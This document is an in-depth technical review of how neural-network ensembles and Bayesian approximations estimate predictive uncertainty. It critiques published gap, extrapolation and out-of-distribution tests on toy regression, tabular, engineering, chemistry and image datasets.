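The best-known extrapolation test has one input variable and 20 training points. In *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) drew the inputs uniformly between −4 and 4 and set the outputs to x³ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. Their network had one hidden layer of 100 units.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the same data and architecture to compare four models: five networks trained on squared error, with the spread of their predictions as the only measure of uncertainty; one network that also predicts a variance; the same network trained with adversarial examples; and an ensemble of five such networks. They plotted each model's mean prediction with a band of three standard deviations. Judging the plots by eye, they concluded that learning the variance improves the error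 bars and that the ensemble helps most far from the training points.

The shape of ReLU networks explains why one network's predicted variance is not enough. Training fits the variance only between −4 and 4, where the noise is the same everywhere. Beyond the last kink, the network's raw variance output z follows a straight line. The recipe makes it positive by computing $\log(1+e^z)$ and adding a tiny constant. The predicted variance therefore shrinks towards that constant, stays level or grows in proportion to distance. Even if it grows, the standard deviation grows only like the square root of distance. The error grows much faster. A network that continues along the tangent of x³ at x = 4 predicts 160 at x = 6, where the true value is 216, so its error is 56, about 19 times the standard deviation of the noise.

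An ensemble adds the variance of its members' means, whose standard deviation grows in proportion to distance if the slopes differ. The total standard deviation would have to be 28 for the true value at x = 6 to lie two standard deviations from the mean prediction. If the members agree at x = 4, their slopes would need a standard deviation of about 14. The error would still eventually outgrow the spread, because every member continues in a straight line while the cubic bends away. At x = 20 the spread would be 224 and the error 7,168, or 32 standard deviations. Good error bars just outside the training range are therefore weak evidence that the error bars will be good much farther out.

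The variance output still matters on familiar data, where the members' predictions tend to agree. On a dataset of songs and their release years, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that 80% intervals based on the spread of five networks trained with squared error contained only 20% of the test values.

### A gap between two clusters

Suppose the training points are (0, 0) and (2, 2). One ReLU network might compute x and another 2 max(0, x − 1). Both fit the data, but at x = 1 the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0, because their kinks are in different places. An ensemble can therefore disagree in a gap between training points if training puts its networks' kinks in different places.

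D'Angelo and Fortuin tested whether training does so. They drew 45 inputs between 1.5 and 2.5 and another 45 between 4.5 and 6, with outputs equal to x sin x plus noise. They trained 50 networks with two hidden layers using each method and plotted the predictions from 0 to 7. As the reference, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that closely approximates the exact Bayesian posterior.

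Ordinary ensembles and ensembles whose members repelled one another in weight space were both too confident between the clusters. Repulsion in function space gave wide error bars there, very similar to those of HMC. This held for both the paper's own update and the Stein update, so the choice of space mattered more than which update was used.

The result is less conclusive than it looks because it comes from one dataset and one random seed, and the ensembles had ten times the usual number of members. The function-space methods also use a prior over functions, whose gradient acts on the members in addition to the repulsion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repulsion.

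Some Bayesian approximations cannot widen in a gap at all. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied mean-field variational inference, which gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fixed input weights and random output weights $w_i$. If $a_i(x)$ is the input to unit i and b is the output bias, the variance of the prediction is

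$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Each squared ReLU is a convex function of x, so the sum is convex too. Between two points, a convex function can't exceed the larger of its values at those points, so uncertainty can't be higher in the gap than on both sides of it. Moving a kink without worsening the fit requires other weights to compensate, which independent weights cannot do. Ensembles don't have this limit because the weights within each member train together.

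The limit is also weaker in deeper networks. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that a mean-field network with three hidden layers gave substantial uncertainty between two clusters, although less than HMC did.

### What a match with the reference proves

HMC computes what follows from a prior and the data. A method that matches HMC has done the Bayesian calculation accurately, but the prior may still describe the world poorly.

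A Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel, $e^{-(x-x')^2/(2\ell^2)}$, shows how much depends on the prior in a gap. With noise-free training points at 0 and 2, the exact posterior variance at x = 1 is

$$v(1) = 1 - \frac{2e^{-1/\ell^2}}{1+e^{-2/\ell^2}}$$

For length scales ℓ of 0.5, 1 and 3, this gives variances of 0.96, 0.35 and 0.006. Each is the correct posterior variance for its length scale, given the same data. A method that reproduced the third exactly would show almost no uncertainty in the gap, which would be a mistake if the true function varied quickly.

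D'Angelo and Fortuin's test used a standard normal prior over the weights, which has no particular connection with x sin x. Hernández-Lobato and Adams described 30,000 HMC samples as the ground truth for the cubic data, even though the true function, x³, was known. On toy data, researchers can check directly how often the true curve falls inside the error bars, which would be better evidence about correctness than resemblance to HMC.

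### Scores for error bars

Three kinds of score are common when there is too much data to judge by eye. The first is the negative log-likelihood. For a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation σ and an error e, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the error is 4. The table shows the score for three predicted standard deviations:

| Predicted standard deviation | Width term | Error term | Negative log-likelihood |
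|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 0.50 | 2.81 |
| 40 | 4.61 | 0.005 | 4.61 |

Error bars ten times too narrow worsen the score by 47 points, while error bars ten times too wide worsen it by less than 2. A few overconfident predictions can therefore dominate the average. The score also depends on the units of the output. Switching from metres to millimetres adds log 1000, or 6.9, to every score, so only differences between scores on the same dataset are meaningful.

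Interval coverage is the share of true values inside the predicted intervals. For a Gaussian, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Coverage shows whether the intervals are the right size on average, but a model that gives every input the same size interval can reach 95%. Coverage also does not measure how far the missed values lie outside their intervals.

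The third kind of score is the correlation between predicted spread and actual error. Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order, so dividing all the error bars by ten leaves it unchanged. A high correlation helps engineers decide which predictions to check first, but doesn't show how large the errors will be. Even perfect error bars don't guarantee a high correlation, because if the noise is equally large everywhere, they all have the same width and can't rank the predictions.

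### Gap splits of tabular data

Researchers usually test regression methods on the UCI datasets, a standard collection of small tables, by holding out random rows. These rows resemble the training data, so Foong and colleagues built gap splits. For each input feature, they sorted the rows by that feature, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest.

They compared ordinary single networks, mean-field networks and two versions of the Laplace approximation. Like the last-layer method of Kristiadi and colleagues, this approximation puts a Gaussian around one network's trained weights. The sampled version draws weights from this Gaussian and runs the network with them. The linearised version treats the network as linear in its weights near the trained values. These are the average negative log-likelihoods of networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, on data about the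 energy needs of buildings and the condition of ship engines:

| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap | Ships, random split | Ships, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.12 | 104.53 | −5.48 | 260.25 |
| Mean-field | 0.82 | 100.16 | −5.79 | 385.33 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.82 | 6.49 | −6.40 | 15.66 |
| Sampled Laplace | 2.77 | 14.08 | −3.19 | −2.20 |

If the single network's error bars on the ship data were about as wide as in the random split, a score of 260 means that its typical error was about 23 predicted standard deviations. Tests on random splits did not reveal this problem. On the energy data, the mean-field network did as well as linearised Laplace in the random split but failed badly in the gap. The authors concluded that only linearised Laplace did well on random splits while avoiding catastrophic results in the gaps, although its score on the ship data still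 worsened by 22 points. Sampled Laplace held up better in the gaps in the ship data, but was much worse on the random split.

A gap in one feature does not always make prediction harder. The single network's score hardly changed on the power plant data (2.85 against 2.89) or the wine data (0.99 against 0.97). On the energy data, the standard error across splits was more than half the average, which suggests that gaps in a few features caused most of the drop in performance. In *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022), ordinary and variational networks again failed completely on the gap test with the ship data.

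Foong and colleagues' results show that good scores on random splits are no evidence of good error bars in a gap. They did not test deep ensembles, but their finding also applies to published ensemble results on random splits.

### Cars and airfoils

Engineering simulations provide harder tests with known answers. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a 2026 study by researchers at NVIDIA, trained networks to predict air pressure and friction on the surfaces of cars. All 3,252 training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The unfamiliar test cars were notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and estates, whose blunt rears differ more from those of fastbacks.

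The study compared an ensemble of five networks with two other methods. One, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network 20 times, randomly switching off some units each time. The other replaces the network's output layer with Gaussian processes and adds a learned estimate of the remaining error.

| | Ensemble | Dropout | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, fastbacks | 68.1% | 51.1% | 90.0% |
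| Same on estates, after rescaling | 94.7% | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| Rank correlation of spread and error, estates | 0.564 | 0.565 | 0.706 |
| AUROC, notchbacks against fastbacks | 0.562 | 0.451 | 0.514 |
| AUROC, estates against fastbacks | 0.883 | 0.650 | 0.719 |
| Pressure error, estates relative to fastbacks | 1.346 | 1.183 | 1.235 |
| Predicted pressure spread, same comparison | 1.108 | 1.029 | 1.039 |

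The ensemble's raw intervals were too narrow even on fastbacks. The researchers widened them by multiplying the spread by factors of 2.6 to 3.4, fitted on 100 other fastbacks. The Gaussian process needed less correction, but mainly because of its learned error estimate. The part of its uncertainty that depends on distance from the training data had a standard deviation only about a tenth of the total.

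Spread did rank the errors moderately well for the ensemble and better for the Gaussian process. But the correlation between spread and error compares points on the same car, and for the ensemble it was almost the same on fastbacks (0.549) as on estates. It mainly shows that spread is larger on parts of a car's surface that are hard to predict, such as the rear edge of the roof.

Recognising an unfamiliar car is a separate task. The ensemble was clearly the best at identifying estates, but no method could reliably distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks. That failure did little harm, because the ensemble's pressure errors were only 4% larger on notchbacks. On estates, the errors were 35% larger, but the predicted spread grew by only 11%. Rescaling can't fix this mismatch, because it multiplies the spread by the same factor for both body styles.

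Engineers often need a single number, such as total drag, rather than a map of pressures. Treating the uncertainty at each surface point as independent makes the drag estimate look far too certain, because independent errors largely cancel. Computing drag separately for each ensemble member gave a standard deviation 15 to 22 times larger. Neither calculation reliably showed which cars had the largest drag errors.

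A second dataset in the study covered airflow around wings, with test angles just outside the training range. The study did not test an ensemble on this dataset. After the same kind of rescaling, typical errors were 4.7 times the predicted standard deviation for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout. So a correction fitted on familiar data may fail under extrapolation, even though it worked fairly well for new body styles.

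### Forces between atoms

Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, because exact quantum calculations are slow. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms, including diamond, graphite and graphene. They built four ensembles of 100 models each: one from different starting weights, one from resampled data, one with dropout, and one from snapshots of a single training run.

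On held-out arrangements like those in training, all four predicted energies to within about 0.01 electronvolts per atom. The researchers then stretched and compressed perfect crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with quantum calculations. Near the normal spacing of graphite and graphene, the reference values fell within one predicted standard deviation. Farther out, the errors grew faster than the spread. For diamond, most reference values were more than one predicted standard deviation away, whereas perfect error bars of that width would miss only about a third. When the diamond crystal was stretched, the predicted energy levelled off instead of rising, and the spread stayed small.

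The networks' tanh activation functions probably also contribute, because their bounded outputs limit how far the members can disagree. Adding members would not help, since 100 is already enough for a stable estimate of the spread.

Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, tested a design that needs less computation on much larger models. They froze a model trained on inorganic crystals and trained between 16 and 64 output layers on its features. On familiar crystals, the rank correlation between the spread of the predictions and their error was as high as 0.64. They then predicted how strongly molecules bind to surfaces in seven unfamiliar datasets.

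The correlation was negative on four of the seven datasets with the smaller model and training set, so the output layers tended to disagree more where the predictions were better. It was negative on only one with the model and training set that covered more materials. The datasets that remained difficult contained medium-sized organic molecules, which are very different from inorganic crystals. The spread was more useful for the coarser task of distinguishing simulations that had settled into a wrong structure from normal ones, which it did better than chance on almost all the datasets.

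Further training on examples from the two hardest datasets made the correlations positive, even for molecules held out of that training. This is practical when some reference calculations are feasible, but it also makes the test inputs more similar to the training data.

### Where plots stop helping

The toy tests are persuasive because a reader can see where the data are missing and whether the error bars widen there. This still works in the plane, as in the star-shaped example of Kobayashi and colleagues. With many inputs, even the distinction between a gap and an edge breaks down. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 training points and 1,000 independent features. A new point from the same source has a chance of 2 in 1,001 of lying outside the training range of any given feature. Its chance of lying outside at least one of the ranges is

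$$1 - \left(1-\frac{2}{1001}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.86$$

Most perfectly ordinary test points are therefore extrapolations in at least one feature.

Researchers often compress such data into two dimensions to plot them. Kurniawan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training data vary most. Two directions captured 98% of the variance, and in the plot the diamond test points barely overlapped the training data. Such a plot can show that an input is unfamiliar but not that it is familiar, because it discards the directions in which the training data vary least. Those are often the directions that the data leave undetermined. In the earlier linear model with two weights, a plot of the first coordinate alone would put the query (1, 3) on top of the training input (1, 0), although the ensemble members disagree at the query.

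## Tests in classification: entropy and detection scores

Tests of classifiers also start with data simple enough to plot. Images are too complex for this, so researchers summarize the uncertainty with histograms or single scores, and the choice of score can change which method looks best.

### Entropy maps in two dimensions

D'Angelo and Fortuin drew 200 training points from five round clusters, one per class, spaced evenly on a circle of radius 5. They trained 100 small networks with each method and coloured the plane by predictive entropy. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) was again the reference.

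Ordinary ensembles and both weight-space methods (repulsion and the Stein update) were uncertain only along the boundaries between classes and around the centre of the circle. Elsewhere they were confident at any distance from the data, and their members seemed to have converged on the same classifier. The function-space Stein update had much the same problem, although it had done well in the gap in the one-dimensional regression data. Only function-space repulsion matched HMC in being confident near the clusters and uncertain away from them.

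D'Angelo and Fortuin describe the uncertainty near the boundaries and the centre as purely aleatoric, but an entropy map can't show whether that is true at the centre. The five classes are equally likely there, so even a perfect classifier would spread its probability evenly. The centre is also five standard deviations from every cluster's mean, so almost no training points fall near it, and this lack of data could also explain the uncertainty.

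Since the source of the data is known, the correct probabilities can be calculated. For equally common round clusters with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ at the same distance from the origin,

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} = (\mu_1-\mu_2)\cdot x$$

On the line from the origin through one cluster's mean, this equals 3.45 times the distance from the origin when the other class is a neighbour. At a distance of 20 it is 69, so the correct classifier is practically certain. By this standard, the weight-space methods' high confidence there was correct, and HMC's confidence was too low. But HMC was not told that the clusters were Gaussian, and the source almost never produces a point that far out. The map therefore tests whether a method flags unfamiliar inputs, but it is a poor test of whether the method's probabilities are correct. It also comes from one dataset and one random seed.

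### Swapping the dataset

A common test with images is to train a network on one dataset and show it another. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and compared histograms of their predictive entropy on new digits and on typeface letters. Ideally, the entropy is near zero for the digits and high for the letters.

They repeated this for different numbers of members, and for Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of random passes through one network. Both methods had low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster as members were added, while dropout remained almost certain about some letters. Adversarial training raised the ensemble's entropy slightly further. The results were similar for networks trained on house numbers and shown CIFAR-10 photographs. A third test used networks trained only on dogs, and their uncertainty about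 other ImageNet pictures improved as the ensemble grew.

Some of the rise on letters would occur with any set of networks. The average of five predictions is also the average of the five possible four-member averages, and the entropy of an average is never lower than the average entropy of the predictions that go into it. So adding members can't lower the expected entropy on any input. The evidence for the ensemble is that its entropy rose a lot on letters and stayed low on digits.

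Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested whether users could rely on confident predictions. They mixed digits with letters and measured accuracy on only the answers above a chosen confidence, as in the later test by He and colleagues. Dropout's accuracy was low even at high thresholds, and the ensemble's was much higher.

Ovadia and co-workers' 2019 comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, became a standard protocol for such tests. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) follow it in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, where they test networks trained on CIFAR-10 on ordinary test images, corrupted versions of them, and images of house numbers. They cite the 2019 study as finding that deep ensembles give robust uncertainty estimates under such shifts and outperform stochastic variational inference, a scalable Bayesian approximation.

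The corrupted images are a case of near shift, since their correct labels are still among those the network can predict. At the strongest corruption, Zamyatin and colleagues found that a single network's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 55.8%, and a deep ensemble's from 95.2% to 57.5%. They also report the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On the corrupted images, the ensemble's error was smaller than the single network's but still large, at 21 percentage points compared with 32.

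### From histograms to scores

Histograms are hard to compare across ten methods, so D'Angelo and Fortuin report several numbers. The entropy ratio is

$$\frac{H_o}{H_t} = \frac{\text{average predictive entropy on OOD images}}{\text{average predictive entropy on familiar test images}}$$

They also compute an AUROC with predictive entropy as the score, and another with model disagreement. Model disagreement is the spread of the members' probabilities around the ensemble's:

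$$\mathrm{MD}^2(x) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(y \mid x)-p(y \mid x)\big)^2\right]$$

The expectation is over the classes. If two members give a class 0.99 and 0.01, each differs from the average by 0.49, so MD is 0.49. If they give 0.6 and 0.4, MD is 0.1. Like mutual information, MD is zero when all members agree.

The entropy ratio can be high when the AUROC is low, because the ratio compares averages, which a few extreme images can dominate. Suppose four familiar images all have an entropy of 0.1. If four OOD images have entropies of 2, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio is 5.4 but the AUROC is 0.25, because three of the four have lower entropy than the familiar images. If all four OOD images instead have an entropy of 0.2, the ratio falls to 2 but the AUROC is a perfect 1.

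### Repulsive ensembles on images

D'Angelo and Fortuin ran two dataset swaps. In the first, 50 small fully connected networks learned to classify clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and the OOD images were handwritten digits. In the second, 20 convolutional networks learned CIFAR-10, and the OOD images were house numbers. The table gives both AUROC scores, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Clothing: entropy | Clothing: disagreement | Clothing: accuracy | CIFAR-10: entropy | CIFAR-10: disagreement | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
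|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.958 | 0.975 | 91.1% | 0.843 | 0.736 | 85.6% |
| Stein, weight space | 0.960 | 0.973 | 91.1% | 0.825 | 0.710 | 85.1% |
| Stein, function space | 0.956 | 0.975 | 89.9% | 0.783 | 0.712 | 84.5% |
| Repulsion, weight space | 0.960 | 0.970 | 91.2% | 0.838 | 0.735 | 85.9% |
| Repulsion, function space | 0.971 | 0.980 | 91.3% | 0.791 | 0.758 | 84.9% |
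| Members with different weight decay | 0.968 | 0.981 | 91.2% | 0.789 | 0.743 | 84.7% |

The repulsion rows use the simple kernel estimate. Two more elaborate estimates gave mostly similar results, although one raised the weight-space scores on clothing to 0.968 and 0.979.

On the clothing data, function-space repulsion improved detection with both entropy and disagreement. But the ordinary ensemble scored 0.975 with disagreement and the repulsive ensemble scored 0.971 with entropy, so switching from entropy to disagreement helped more than adding repulsion. Giving members different amounts of weight decay, without repulsion, worked just as well as repulsion when measured by disagreement.

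D'Angelo and Fortuin report that function-space repulsion reduced the entropy score on CIFAR-10 from 0.843 to 0.791 and increased the disagreement score from 0.736 to 0.758. An engineer who can choose the score would still prefer the ordinary ensemble with entropy, because 0.843 is the highest value for that dataset.

The CIFAR-10 figures contradict the table's caption, in which D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods improve on ordinary ensembles in accuracy and diversity. Function-space repulsion lowered accuracy, and weight-space repulsion slightly lowered the ratio of disagreement on OOD inputs to disagreement on familiar ones (1.661, against 1.667 for the ordinary ensemble).

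### Winning and losing on the same images

Predictive entropy is the average entropy of the members plus their mutual information, so a method can improve the second part and spoil the first. A made-up example with two familiar and two OOD images shows how. Each cell gives average member entropy + mutual information = predictive entropy:

| Image | Ordinary ensemble | Repulsive ensemble |
|---|---|---|
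| Familiar, easy | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Familiar, hard | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |
| OOD, first | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| OOD, second | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |

In the ordinary ensemble, both OOD images have higher entropy than both familiar ones, so the entropy AUROC is 1. The first OOD image has lower mutual information than the hard familiar one, so the mutual information AUROC is 0.75. Repulsion raises the mutual information of the OOD images and brings the mutual information AUROC to 1. It also makes each member's prediction for the hard familiar image less confident. That image now has higher entropy than the first OOD image, so the entropy AUROC falls to 0.75.

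Something like this probably happened on CIFAR-10. Function-space repulsion raised the disagreement ratio from 1.67 to 1.75 but reduced the entropy ratio from 2.24 to 1.97. The lower accuracy suggests that individual members became worse classifiers, as expected if repulsion on training images interferes with fitting them. D'Angelo and Fortuin do not report the members' average entropy, so this explanation is a guess.

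### High entropy on unfamiliar images is a poor target

Some studies report only the entropy on OOD images. A model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every image has the maximum possible entropy, 2.303, but its accuracy is 10%, its entropy ratio is 1 and its AUROC is 0.5.

Entropy can rise without any improvement in detection. For example, multiplying every class probability by 0.8 and dividing the remaining 0.2 equally among the classes raises the entropy of any prediction that isn't already uniform. But the order of the images by highest class probability stays the same, so a detector that uses this score does no better. In the experiments of Zamyatin and colleagues, dropout raised the average entropy on house numbers from 0.480 to 0.608 but didn't improve detection. Its AUROC was 0.884, compared with 0.893 for the single network without dropout, a difference within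 the variation between runs.

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) report such figures in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, a study of distillation. Distillation trains a student network to copy the outputs of one or more teachers, usually to save computation. Their teachers were four networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The student was a BatchEnsemble, a design by Wen, Tran and Ba whose members share most of their weights. It had 37 million weights, compared with 146 million for the four teachers combined.

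Accurate teachers give almost identical outputs on the training images, so a student that copies them there learns little about where they differ. Nam and colleagues therefore shift each training image slightly before the student copies the teachers' outputs:

1. Pick one teacher at random, and draw a random number between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. Multiply that teacher's class probabilities by these numbers and add up the results.
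3. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises this sum fastest.
4. Train each student member to match its own teacher on the shifted image, and to predict the correct label on the original.

The teachers disagreed much more on these images than on images with random noise. The student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 80.5% with ordinary distillation to 81.9%, close to the teachers' 82.5%.

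Nam and colleagues compare entropy histograms on images of house numbers, which are OOD inputs. The student's average entropy was 2.072 and the teachers' was 2.093, which they describe as almost a match. The comparison makes sense for a student meant to imitate its teachers, since a higher value than theirs would also be an error. Judging how well the student detects OOD inputs also requires the entropy on familiar images. The teachers averaged 0.894 on CIFAR-100, so their entropy was 2.3 times as high on house numbers. A student with the same OOD entropy would be a much worse detector if its entropy on familiar images were, say, 1.8.

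Entropy figures also can't be compared between problems with different numbers of classes. The corresponding CIFAR-10 teachers, which were smaller networks, averaged an entropy of only 0.814 on house numbers, but that was 5.9 times their average of 0.139 on familiar images.

### BatchEnsemble and the single network

Zamyatin and colleagues examined whether BatchEnsemble members differ enough to count as an ensemble. In each layer, all members share a weight matrix W, and member i has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$. Its weights are

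$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. This amounts to rescaling the layer's inputs by $s_i$ and its outputs by $r_i$. For a 512 × 512 layer and four members, BatchEnsemble needs about 266,000 numbers, while four separate matrices need about 1,049,000.

All methods in the comparison used ResNet-18, a medium-sized convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images were house numbers:

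| Method | Accuracy | Entropy, familiar | Entropy, OOD | Disagreement, OOD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.073 | 0.480 | – | 0.893 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.120 | 0.608 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.136 | 0.829 | 0.277 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.088 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.888 |

Disagreement here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same as mutual information when the predictions are equally weighted. BatchEnsemble had almost no disagreement, and its other results were close to the single network's. The deep ensemble was the best detector, but its entropy ratio was 6.1, lower than the single network's 6.6. This order is uncertain because the single network's OOD entropy varied so much between runs.

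A test on handwritten digits confirmed the lack of diversity. The four members of a small BatchEnsemble chose the same class for almost every image, whether familiar, corrupted or OOD, and the cosine similarity of their weights was close to 1. The members of a deep ensemble differed from one another in both their predictions and their weights.

Zamyatin and colleagues relate this result to a proof that the weights BatchEnsemble can reach are a vanishingly small part of those available to separate networks. The proof is correct but doesn't explain the result, because BatchEnsemble can still represent diverse members. A zero in $r_i$ switches off a hidden unit for member i, so two members could each use a different half of the units and behave as separate, narrower networks. Training evidently doesn't find such members, and nothing in the loss rewards finding them. The distillation results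 of Nam and colleagues support this reading, because BatchEnsemble became noticeably more diverse when its members learned from different teachers on suitably shifted images.

The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results, using wider, deeper networks trained for 250 to 375 passes through the data rather than 75. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to this difference in scale. They add that the original study did not measure disagreement, so its gains may have come from capacity.

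### Credal ensembles

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that a model treats as possible, instead of a single averaged one. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) build such sets from an ensemble and also change how they train its members.

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model for the worst case among a range of possible test distributions. In this version, a member learns only from the examples in each batch that have the highest loss, as if future data might consist mainly of hard cases. Each member uses a different fraction of the batch. With five members and batches of 128 images, they learn from the hardest 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 images. Wang and colleagues argue that disagreement then reflects different assumptions about future data as well as random starting weights.

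To score an image, the method takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. The score is the highest entropy minus the lowest among all distributions within these limits. Suppose two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The entropy then ranges from 0.325 to 0.673, so the score is 0.348, whereas the mutual information is only 0.063.

The experiments include both kinds of training with both kinds of score, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. These are AUROC values for five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10:

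| Training | Score | House numbers | Scenes (Places365) | CIFAR-100 | Clothing | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mutual information | 0.924 | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.923 | 0.877 |
| Ordinary | Entropy range | 0.938 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.941 | 0.888 |
| Hard examples | Mutual information | 0.953 | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.931 | 0.889 |
| Hard examples | Entropy range | 0.966 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.951 | 0.898 |

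The new score adds between 0.9 and 2.0 points in all ten comparisons and needs no retraining. However, finding the highest and lowest entropies took about 60 times as long as making the predictions.

The new training adds between 0.8 and 2.9 points, but it is less clear that learning from hard examples is the reason. In the 20-member version, each new member classified between 95.2% and 95.6% of familiar images correctly, compared with 94.1% to 94.5% for ordinary members. Wang and colleagues credit the new training, but one of the 20 members learns from the whole of every batch, like an ordinary network, and it was no less accurate than the others. Some other difference between the training runs must have contributed.

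Wang and colleagues also had the hardest-trained member learn from 90% of each batch instead of 50%, which made the training of all five members close to ordinary. The AUROC stayed the same on four of the OOD datasets and fell only from 0.966 to 0.961 on house numbers. The researchers interpret this as robustness to the setting, but it also means that the range of training fractions, which was supposed to make the disagreement informative, hardly matters.

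### What moves the rankings

The ranking of methods can depend on which OOD images are used in the test. An earlier credal method from 2024, whose networks output a lower and an upper probability for each class, did slightly worse than an ordinary ensemble at detecting house numbers (0.943 against 0.948 with 20 members) but better at detecting scenes (0.918 against 0.900).

The 2024 method failed a different kind of test. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from other hospitals with other scanners. They rejected the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy should rise as more images are rejected, but with this method it fell. Users often need uncertainty to predict errors, which this test measures. Swapping datasets only tests whether uncertainty separates two sources of images.

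The network often matters more than the diversity method. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained an ordinary deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, tested it on house numbers, and got an AUROC of 0.843 with entropy. Wang and colleagues got 0.948 with mutual information on the same task. Both ensembles had 20 members, but the first was 85.6% accurate and the second 95.7%. The gap is even larger for disagreement alone, which reached only 0.736 in the first study. Repulsion changed that score by about 0.02. D'Angelo and Fortuin's results are therefore weak evidence about what repulsion would do for a modern classifier, and they don't show that disagreement is a poor score for CIFAR-10 in general.

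The data used for tuning can also favour some methods over others. D'Angelo and Fortuin searched over learning rates and numbers of members, and chose different learning rates for different methods. They list the values they tried but not the data they used to compare them. Wang and colleagues kept their own method at its default settings but reported the best results over a range of settings for two competing methods, which gave those two an advantage. Choosing settings by accuracy on familiar images would favour methods that leave accuracy unchanged over those that deliberately give up some accuracy to increase disagreement. Tuning on the OOD test images would favour settings that happen to suit those images.

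The comparison also depends on ensemble size. With mutual information as the score, hard-example training did better than ordinary training on house numbers by 2.9 points with five members, worse by 0.1 with 15, and better by 0.9 with 20. The ordinary ensemble's score rose from 0.924 with five members to 0.953 with 15, then fell to 0.948 with 20. A study with a single ensemble size could therefore have favored either method.

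The uncertainty estimate also depends on the number of ensemble members, even on familiar images. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over all possible groups of five. Mutual information, the supposedly epistemic part, rose by 21%, from 0.0585 with five members to 0.0706 with all ten, although the individual networks were unchanged. The average entropy of the members stayed at 0.048. A rejection threshold chosen for five members would therefore reject more of the familiar images with ten.

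## Whether disagreement accounts for the ensemble's advantage

Deep ensembles usually detect unfamiliar inputs better than single networks do. The common explanation is that their members disagree more on those inputs, because the shared training data keep their predictions similar on familiar inputs and nothing does so elsewhere. Diversity methods rely on this explanation, since if disagreement produces the advantage, more disagreement should produce a larger one. However, an ensemble's predictive uncertainty also includes the average uncertainty of its members, which rises on unfamiliar inputs too. Disagreement could therefore be higher on unfamiliar inputs and still add little to the members' individual uncertainty.

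### Comparing images on which members are equally uncertain

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested the explanation by comparing familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p by

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$$

This is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 − 1/K when K classes are equally likely. Like entropy, it splits into two parts:

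ensemble uncertainty = variance between members + average member uncertainty

The variance is summed over the classes. Suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction, (0.7, 0.3), has an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference between 0.42 and 0.34 is the variance, 0.08.

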